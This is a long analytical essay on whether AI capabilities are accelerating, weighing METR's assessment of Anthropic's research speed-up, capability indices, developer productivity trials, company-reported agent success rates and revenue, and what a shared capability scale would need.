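*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) attributes the break to a single breakthrough, reasoning. The paper fits S-shaped curves to METR's data and forecasts that the effect will fade, leading to a plateau in the near future unless another breakthrough of similar size follows. Its curves fit past results better than METR's exponential, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous because their model has more adjustable numbers. The plateau had not arrived by November, when METR's horizon reached about a working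 week. Progress may still depend on occasional breakthroughs, as the paper assumes, but the 2024 data can't show when the next one will come.

Up to September 2026, the ECI fits a single break followed by steady growth better than continuing superlinear growth. Measured in minutes of human working time, this is a change from one exponential to a faster one. The jump in mathematics and programming is probably real, but nobody has shown that the rate would still have doubled on a fixed set of tests.

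## Did it speed up again in 2025 and 2026?

On the public ECI, progress sped up in 2024 and then held a steady rate for about two years. Inside Anthropic, it seems to have sped up again around October 2025. The main evidence is METR's assessment, published on November 5, 2026, of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. If AI helps to build better AI, growth could keep accelerating instead of settling at a new rate.

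### What METR could see

METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

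The most valuable data concerned unreleased models. METR did not try these models itself, but it had their benchmark scores and knew when each one became available to most Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) calls this one of the most useful dates in the assessment. With it, an unreleased model can be placed on the same timeline as the public ones.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can examine the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, but they have to trust METR about much of the rest.

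### The speed-up on Anthropic's index

In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would hardly count as a speed-up, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

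This is a practical example of Lewis's objection to the ECI's intervals. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the choice of score curve matters most when scores are near the maximum.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. If that was true of the models just before October 2025, the line leading up to them is too flat and the line after them too steep, so the real speed-up is closer to 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case the rivals' scores overstate their ability, and including them makes the comparison worse. Testing all the models on newly written tasks would help decide between these explanations, because tuning to familiar benchmarks would raise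 scores less on new tasks.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the change that followed. If its normal rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15, a rise of 29 points a year would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times.

METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Its judgement relied partly on the redacted evidence.

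Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

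The exact size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the policy's test for "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already met it. But an index consistent with a speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times can't show whether a company is just above or just below two.

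### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, the simplest reading of the 80% figure is that the rate would be about 1.2 times its old level without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

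METR thinks that other factors played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

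In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, for good reason. An earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Also, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

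### A single jump or a faster rate?

The first sign of a change was Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic's earlier frontier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, had followed a trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead.

That spring, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell what this meant. Mythos was only one data point. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. An unusually big increase in training computation would make some future progress arrive early, but the company couldn't repeat such an increase every few months.

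The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, is smaller than Mythos and was only about one point above the old line, which is within the margin of error. For a while, a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate explained the data well.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks this argument fails once the unreleased internal models are included. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for a recent Haiku model.

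But a jump and a faster rate could both have happened. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's plot in several ways to see how much the conclusion depended on the lines.

| Models and lines | What the fit suggests |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, including unreleased models | A rate 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 |
| Public models only | A jump at Mythos Preview could explain most of the change |
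| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope, leaving out the mid-sized Sonnet models | A rate 1.63 times as fast after the jump |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | A rate 1.69 times as fast |
| Recent models without Mythos | A rise of 34.8 points a year |

The ten-week delay gives a new model time to affect research. Researchers have to learn to use it, and their discoveries then have to go into another training run.

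The trend in the last row can't last alongside the others. The Mythos models have been improving by 27 to 29 points a year, so smaller models gaining 34.8 points a year would soon overtake them. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up partly by learning from Mythos's outputs. If so, their steep trend would reflect the earlier jump as well as new progress.

dprkay's tentative conclusion is that Anthropic has recently reached about twice its old rate, but that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. This is plausible, and it differs from METR's single change of slope, because it means that progress was still accelerating during the year. But it is a reading of a few points on a published plot, and dprkay also suggests that the apparent pattern could be noise.

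### The steadier public measures

The public ECI shows much less sign of a second break. Its yearly gains were nearly constant up to September 2026. *The Epoch Brief - October 23, 2026* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend in November, but that is a single score.

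METR's measures don't clearly show a second break either. Its capability index, the MCI, had no break in early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. The latest estimate of the doubling time for time horizons is about 3.6 months, between the previous version's estimates of 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024, but the tasks have changed too much for an exact comparison. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so a recent change could be difficult to see.

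Three differences might reconcile the ECI with METR's analysis of Anthropic:

- The ECI frontier includes every developer, so a company can speed up while it is still behind without changing the frontier at all.
- The two indices use different tests. Todd's best guess was that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives more of the ECI at the top.
- The ECI covers only released models. A constant delay between internal use and release would shift the public curve without changing its slope, but a growing delay could hide a speed-up.

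Google DeepMind also found that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

A month later, the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, put more emphasis on AI's contribution in an interview by Morris (2026) for the Financial Times, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*. According to The News International's account of the interview, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

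The two statements can both be true. As a field matures, new ideas usually take more work to find, so a lab may need more and more help from AI to keep progressing at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu's remark is evidence that AI is useful in DeepMind's research, but it doesn't include a rate of progress to compare with the October figures. Outsiders also can't check the index behind those figures.

### One doubling for each company?

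nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no feedback from AI to AI research. The argument starts from each company's own best scores on the ordinary ECI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's did not change then. It roughly doubled in late 2025 instead, and has also looked fairly steady since.

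The industry's frontier seemed to accelerate in 2024 because OpenAI moved into the lead. Anthropic has now moved into the lead too. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore doubled once, and the frontier is not rising at four times its original rate.

Suppose OpenAI's rate of improvement rose from 7 to 14 points a year, and Anthropic's later rose from 9 to 18. The frontier would rise by 14 points a year while OpenAI led and by 18 once Anthropic overtook it. That is only about 1.3 times as fast, even though Anthropic's own rate had doubled. This could explain why METR's study of one company found a large change while the ECI has shown little.

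Mythos Preview is consistent with this. Todd mentions outside estimates that put it roughly on the ECI's trend, although Anthropic's own index put it far ahead. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, which someone had converted to the public scale. A model can be far above its own company's trend but close to the industry's if the company had been behind.

nostalgebraist therefore asks why the second break should have a different cause from the first. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's doubling, and people attributed it to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later. METR's own view that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025 leaves room for this.

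Late reinforcement learning may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic was already gaining from later stages of training before the break. In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released eight months earlier, but scored 10.5 AECI points higher. If nostalgebraist is right, the scale or quality of reinforcement learning must have increased greatly in late 2025. Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster since April 2026, and reinforcement learning comes too late in training to cause that.

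METR attributes 80% to AI, which directly challenges the argument, but its reasons are redacted. Outsiders therefore have to weigh a public pattern in noisy data against the private judgement of people who saw much more. The two are compatible if reinforcement learning started the break and AI's contribution grew later. They lead to different forecasts, though. If Anthropic is repeating OpenAI's experience, its progress should continue in a straight line at the new rate, but if AI is now the main cause, the rate may rise again as the models improve.

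### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She first asks how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall rate of progress.

Models improve through more training computation and through better methods, which Anthropic has called compute multipliers because they get more from the same computation. Suppose each contributed half of the old rate of improvement. If the contribution from computation stays the same, the contribution from better methods must triple for the total rate to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3 on reasonable assumptions, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

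Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment computation)

With the same computation, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she thinks the labour needed today may be closer to ten times as much. She compares this to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside.

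That is close to the factor of 12 in the staff polls, but the match is weak evidence. Her estimate could easily be much higher or lower, and people tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them. In the spring, Todd cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI had multiplied researchers' productivity by only about 1.6, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. AI would have had to become much more useful within months for both estimates to be right.

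Nothing so far depends on Anthropic's rate rising beyond twice the old one. Cotra assumes further acceleration only in the next step, where better models speed up researchers more, and the researchers then produce better models even sooner. She calls this a naive extrapolation, and it would lead to superintelligence within a year.

A simplified version shows how much depends on that step. It divides future progress into blocks, each equal to what Anthropic would have achieved in two years at its old rate. In the first case, the company stays at twice the old rate, and in the second, its rate doubles after every block.

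| Blocks completed | Months needed at a steady rate | Months needed if the rate keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 21 |
| 4 | 48 | 22.5 |

In the second case, the blocks take 12, 6, 3 and then 1.5 months, so progress would become infinite within two years. Real limits would slow progress long before then. The strength of the feedback matters as much as its existence. If each block raised the rate by only 10%, progress would take 11 years to become infinite.

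Diminishing returns work against acceleration. By Cotra's own reasoning, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate, because human labour isn't growing any faster than before. For progress to accelerate, AI's help has to grow even faster. So reports that AI is doing more and more of the research aren't enough to show that her last step is right.

According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That makes continued acceleration more plausible, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. The AECI so far provides evidence of one speed-up, and anyone who expects several more is relying mainly on the mechanism.

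### When the data could tell them apart

A year of scores is too short to tell whether growth sped up once or kept speeding up. If Anthropic's AECI rose by 29 points between October 2025 and October 2026, it might have risen at a constant rate all year, or the rate might have climbed steadily from 15 points a year at the start to 43 at the end.

| Months after October 2025 | Total gain at a constant rate | Total gain at a rising rate | Difference |
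|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| 18 | 43.5 | 54 | 10.5 |

The two paths stay within 3.5 points of each other for the first year. If the AECI's margins of error are two or three points either way, like the ECI's, a handful of models isn't enough to tell the paths apart reliably. One unusually large model, such as Mythos Preview, could also change which path appears to fit better.

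By April 2027 the paths would be more than 10 points apart, enough to notice even with few models. The test would work best if Anthropic published scores for its internal models, with the dates when staff began using them, and kept the same benchmarks.

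## Do gains on these scales carry over to real work?

Capability indices and time horizons summarise how models do on tests. Even if both showed exactly the same pace of progress, an employer who relied on them could still misjudge how much work AI will do. Entrance exams have the same weakness, so a university might check whether applicants with higher marks go on to do better in their degrees.

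Checking a growth rate is harder than checking a ranking. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on an index, while the time they save an office worker rises from 2 hours a week to 5, then 7, then 8. The index ranks the models correctly, but it rises steadily while their usefulness grows by less each year. Another index might overstate what models can do by the same factor of ten every year and still give the right growth rate.

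*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon because "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". The horizon is expressed in hours of human work, which are easier to understand than percentages, but METR still measures it on self-contained tasks that software can score.

### METR's trials with software developers

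The most direct check is to time people doing their own work with and without AI. METR did this in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks. The tasks came from open-source projects that the developers had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

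Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

These developers knew their projects so well that there was less time for AI to save. The best models at the time had a time horizon of about an hour, which led many people to expect a clear benefit, but that horizon compares models with people who are new to a project. The developers also had to bring the AI's code up to a standard that automated tests don't check.

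METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer models. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

One reason is that some developers refused to take part, or kept some tasks out of the trial, because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI would help with, the measured saving is 8%.

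Developers also now run several agents at once. Someone who used to finish three one-hour tasks in three hours might give all three to agents and finish them together after two hours. Each task would take twice as long, but the developer's output per hour would rise by half. METR has been exploring other methods, including using transcripts of agents' work to estimate time saved.

The two trials and the benchmarks both indicate that models became more useful during 2025, but the gain in the trials was much smaller. Tasks took 19% more time with AI in the first trial and 18% less in the second, so developers' speed with AI, relative to working without it, rose about 1.45-fold. Over roughly the same period, the frontier time horizon grew about fivefold. The trials are too noisy to give a growth rate, and the second probably understates the benefit, but their results are not close to a fivefold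 gain.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents at AI companies could finish projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify, as it is when rewriting existing software or looking for security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary.

METR's November update added tasks to test this difference. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said researchers need to do much more work to understand them fully.

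These results show that a model can have a time horizon of a working week and still fail at work that METR's own staff do routinely, but not how fast models are improving at such work. If the test is whether a design is useful, a model that just misses gets the same zero as one that fails badly. METR could learn more by giving partial credit and running older models on the same tasks.

A reader of Todd's essay on acceleration argued that a junior developer who becomes good at projects lasting several weeks isn't automatically ready to plan and guide a million-line program over several years. If models are similar, their ability to complete longer well-specified tasks may be weak evidence of good judgment.

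There is some evidence that models are starting to contribute ideas as well as labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews at OpenAI in which researchers said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. That would be a notable change between the two models, although it rests on a few people's accounts of who thought of what. The researchers also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

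### What the companies count

The most detailed published figures on how agents handle real requests come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

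EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates that OpenAI published in November for agents working without intervention. On tasks of two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. If monitoring grew from 30% to 60% of a workload made up of just these two types, average success would rise from 41% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also lower the average, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI could separate changes in the tasks from improvement in the agents by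 running its March models on a sample of October's requests.

Anthropic measures something different, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. It estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A threshold like this can exaggerate sudden change. If Claude's share of every task went from 45% to 55%, the index would jump from zero to 100%.

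According to Google, about 88% of its code changes still needed a person. That figure depends on both what the model could have done alone and how the company's engineers like to work.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the data from OpenAI and Google to estimate an 80% horizon for real work. The horizon that benchmarks would predict for the same models was 33 times as long as his estimate at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The horizon on the AI 2027 scenario's path was 111 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 114 times as long for Google.

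Naam puts the benchmark frontier on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. That puts the real horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, whereas the benchmarks predicted between six and seven hours for the models those companies were using. The ratios of 133 and 177 compare the companies' agents with the best model anywhere, so they aren't evidence that the gap grew from 33.

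The twelve-minute figure can be consistent with OpenAI's claim in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some very long tasks under human direction and still fail one short request in five without help.

The two sides of Naam's comparison differ in several ways:

| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's internal data |
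|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fixed, self-contained and fully specified | Whatever researchers choose to delegate |
| Length | Timed with people where possible, otherwise estimated | Estimated for every task |
| Success | Mostly an automatic check of the result | An AI classifier's judgment, with no human intervention |
| Left out | Attempts that exploit the scoring system | Tasks with uncertain outcomes |

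Some of these differences make the horizon for real work look too short. When a researcher steps in to clarify a vague request, a likely success is counted as a failure, whereas METR writes its instructions carefully in advance. Random errors in the estimated lengths also mix short and long tasks, which makes success appear to depend less on length and lowers the 80% horizon.

The benchmark figures are also partly estimates, because Naam did not have METR results for every model and so converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons. His critics objected that the index might not be the best measure for this. But about 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, and the 33-fold gap is about five doublings. To remove the gap, the conversion would have to be wrong by about 25 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

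Critics also suggested that Anthropic, which is missing from the comparison, might be far ahead. Naam used little of Anthropic's data because the company has published less and redacted the most informative evidence from METR's assessment. But a lead of five doublings would be 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. A lead of that size is very unlikely, because OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on the public ECI in October.

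The most important objection is that some real tasks are impossible. METR bases most of its task lengths on people who succeeded, so it knows that those tasks can be done. Researchers often ask for things that can't be done, such as making an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length, and success on the rest follows METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. To reach 80% overall, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks. Its 80% horizon falls to a fifth of what it would be if every request were possible, while its 50% horizon falls only to two-thirds. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

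In this example, accounting for impossible tasks would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about 7. Nobody has published the real share of impossible tasks, but the example shows that they can greatly distort a comparison of 80% horizons between real work and a benchmark. The gap is probably real and large, since the judgment tasks and the developer trials also suggest one, but 33 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

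### A lower level or slower growth?

If the real horizon is always a thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, both double at the same speed. Someone who relied on benchmarks would expect each ability about 18 months too early but would get the growth rate right. Naam makes the stronger claim that AI performance on real work is also improving more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

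OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. We can treat the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages give both growth rates. At 50% success, the time horizon on real work is growing almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, where it doubles every 3.6 months. At 80%, it has hardly grown, which agrees with Naam. The curve's slope fell from 0.69 to 0.46 because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

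The 80% figures are less reliable because they extrapolate from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of about 15 minutes, so they depend heavily on the slope of that extrapolation. Impossible or badly specified requests could also slow the growth of the 80% horizon even while agents improve quickly. But those failures matter to employers too, and a company that needs an 80% success rate would have seen little change in seven months.

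Naam therefore has good evidence for his claim about the level but weaker evidence for his claim about growth. He is right to advise relying more on data from real work, but seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, aren't enough to show that real-world progress is slow.

### Money as the measure

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. That fits his main objection to test scores, which is that people must infer the skill being tested from the score, and then infer what they care about from that skill. Payments require much less of this inference because customers evaluate the whole product, including its reliability and judgment as well as the skills that benchmarks test.

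Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. It is also a true ratio scale. Its growth appears superexponential. In spring 2026, he calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

Much of the acceleration in combined revenue may come from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The next table shows what happens when one company starts with $10 million in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 million and grows tenfold every year.

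| Year | Slower company ($ million) | Faster company ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |

Growth in the total speeds up every year, although neither company's own growth does. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it had become the larger company and had less market share left to win. Its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted this could last, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many customers.

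Revenue can also move differently from usefulness. Competition from free models pushes prices down, so customers may get far more value than they pay for. A price cut can lower revenue even as people use AI more. Companies need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, so this year's sales partly reflect what models could do last year.

Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in income. Lewis's example is football, where the greatest players don't run ten times faster than ordinary professionals but can earn far more, perhaps because winners take most of the rewards. If most customers want the best coding model, a slight lead could bring in most of the market's revenue.

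Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. If the remaining 60% could then do the work of the full team, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers put this multiplier at 4 on average for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, but thinks that was too high. The OpenAI trade was hypothetical, and losing colleagues is unpleasant for reasons other than lost output, but respondents had to weigh AI against something they value.

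Actual use has grown much faster. OpenAI and EconoTimes report that the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers don't pay these prices, and the total rises whenever they switch to a more expensive model. It also doesn't measure how much research they produce.

Productivity, or output per hour, comes closest to what most people mean by usefulness, but it responds slowly to gains in capability because the parts of a job that AI can't do become bottlenecks. If AI does half of a job ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Making the first half 100 times as fast raises this only to about 2. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its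 researchers' effort. Productivity could therefore level off while capability is still growing exponentially, then rise quickly once AI can do the rest of the job.

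## What would a shared scale have to satisfy?

A shared scale of AI capability would need nine properties. Seven matter even if the scale is only used to rank today's models. To show that capability growth is speeding up, it would also need the other two, and stricter versions of some of the seven.

### What a ranking needs

The makers of a shared scale have to state what it measures. A company choosing a coding assistant and a government worried about cyberattacks may have good reasons to rank the same two models in opposite orders. If the makers say only that the scale measures "capability", they still decide which abilities matter most when they weight the tests, but nobody else can see how.

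The scale also needs enough range to distinguish weak models from strong ones. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete only tasks that take programmers about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take them about three hours, more than 5,000 times as long. Most benchmarks cover a far smaller range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later.

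One remedy is a score with no maximum. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But the score covers one narrow skill, and hardware must eventually limit the speed-up.

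Tasks should keep the same relative difficulty for different kinds of model. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance and require it before they compare two groups of people. Suppose long sums are harder than a trivia quiz for non-reasoning models, but the quiz is harder for reasoning models. The ranking of a reasoning model against a non-reasoning one then depends on how many questions of each type the test contains.

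Comparing models from different developers requires giving them all the same tasks, tools and computation. Published pretraining losses don't meet this requirement because, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes, each company uses its own code.

A ranking also needs margins of error, because two models a point apart may be equally good. It should agree with results that weren't used to build it, such as success on customers' requests. Finally, it has to resist gaming. A shared scale would attract more gaming than an ordinary benchmark. Developers want high scores when they sell a model, but would want low ones if a limit depended on the score.

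### What a claim of acceleration adds

A shared scale would let us compare one year's gain with another's only if equal steps on it stood for equal amounts of something specific, such as minutes, bits or odds of success.

The reference points also have to stay fixed. An index that set the average of each year's models at 100 would rank the models within each year correctly but show no progress from year to year.

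Some of the other requirements become stricter. The scale's range has to cover the whole period without a gap, and tasks have to keep the same relative difficulty for the earliest and latest models. Gaming does less harm if it inflates every year's scores equally, but that is difficult to check. But the scale doesn't have to be comparable across developers if the claim concerns a single company, as with METR's analysis of Anthropic.

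### Rating what each question demands

In most indices, the difficulty of a test depends on which models have taken it. ADeLe (annotated demand levels), the General Scales framework that a reader recommended to Vaintrob, avoids this by rating what each question requires. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate 18 kinds of demand, including comprehension, attention, logical reasoning and several fields of knowledge. Each has a rubric that runs from level 0 (no demand) to 5+ (anything beyond the highest description).

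In the rubric for spatial and physical reasoning, copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing instructions for assembling a complex machine is level 5. A language model applies the rubrics. It might rate a question about the thrown ball 3 for spatial and physical reasoning, 2 for knowledge of natural science, 1 for comprehension and 0 for understanding other people. The first version has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and 289,944 ratings, 18 for each question, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

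To turn ratings into an ability profile, the researchers take each of the 18 dimensions in turn and keep the questions that demand at least as much on that dimension as on any other. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. If a model answers 94% of level-2 questions correctly, 80% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its ability on that dimension is 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time.

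Unlike its ECI, a model's profile doesn't change when someone tests another model. The ratings also predict which new questions a model will get right, including questions from benchmarks the predictor has never seen. That is better evidence of validity than agreement with other rankings.

The scale is weakest at the top, because no question in the first version has a rating above 5 and the abilities of the strongest models are therefore extrapolations. On the curve from the example, a model that gets 94% of level-5 questions right has an ability of 7, and one that gets 98.5% right has an ability of 8. A few wrong answer keys could account for that one-level difference.

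Unevenness within a profile also causes errors. If a physics question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in physics, a model that knows no physics will fail it, and the failure will count against its mathematics score.

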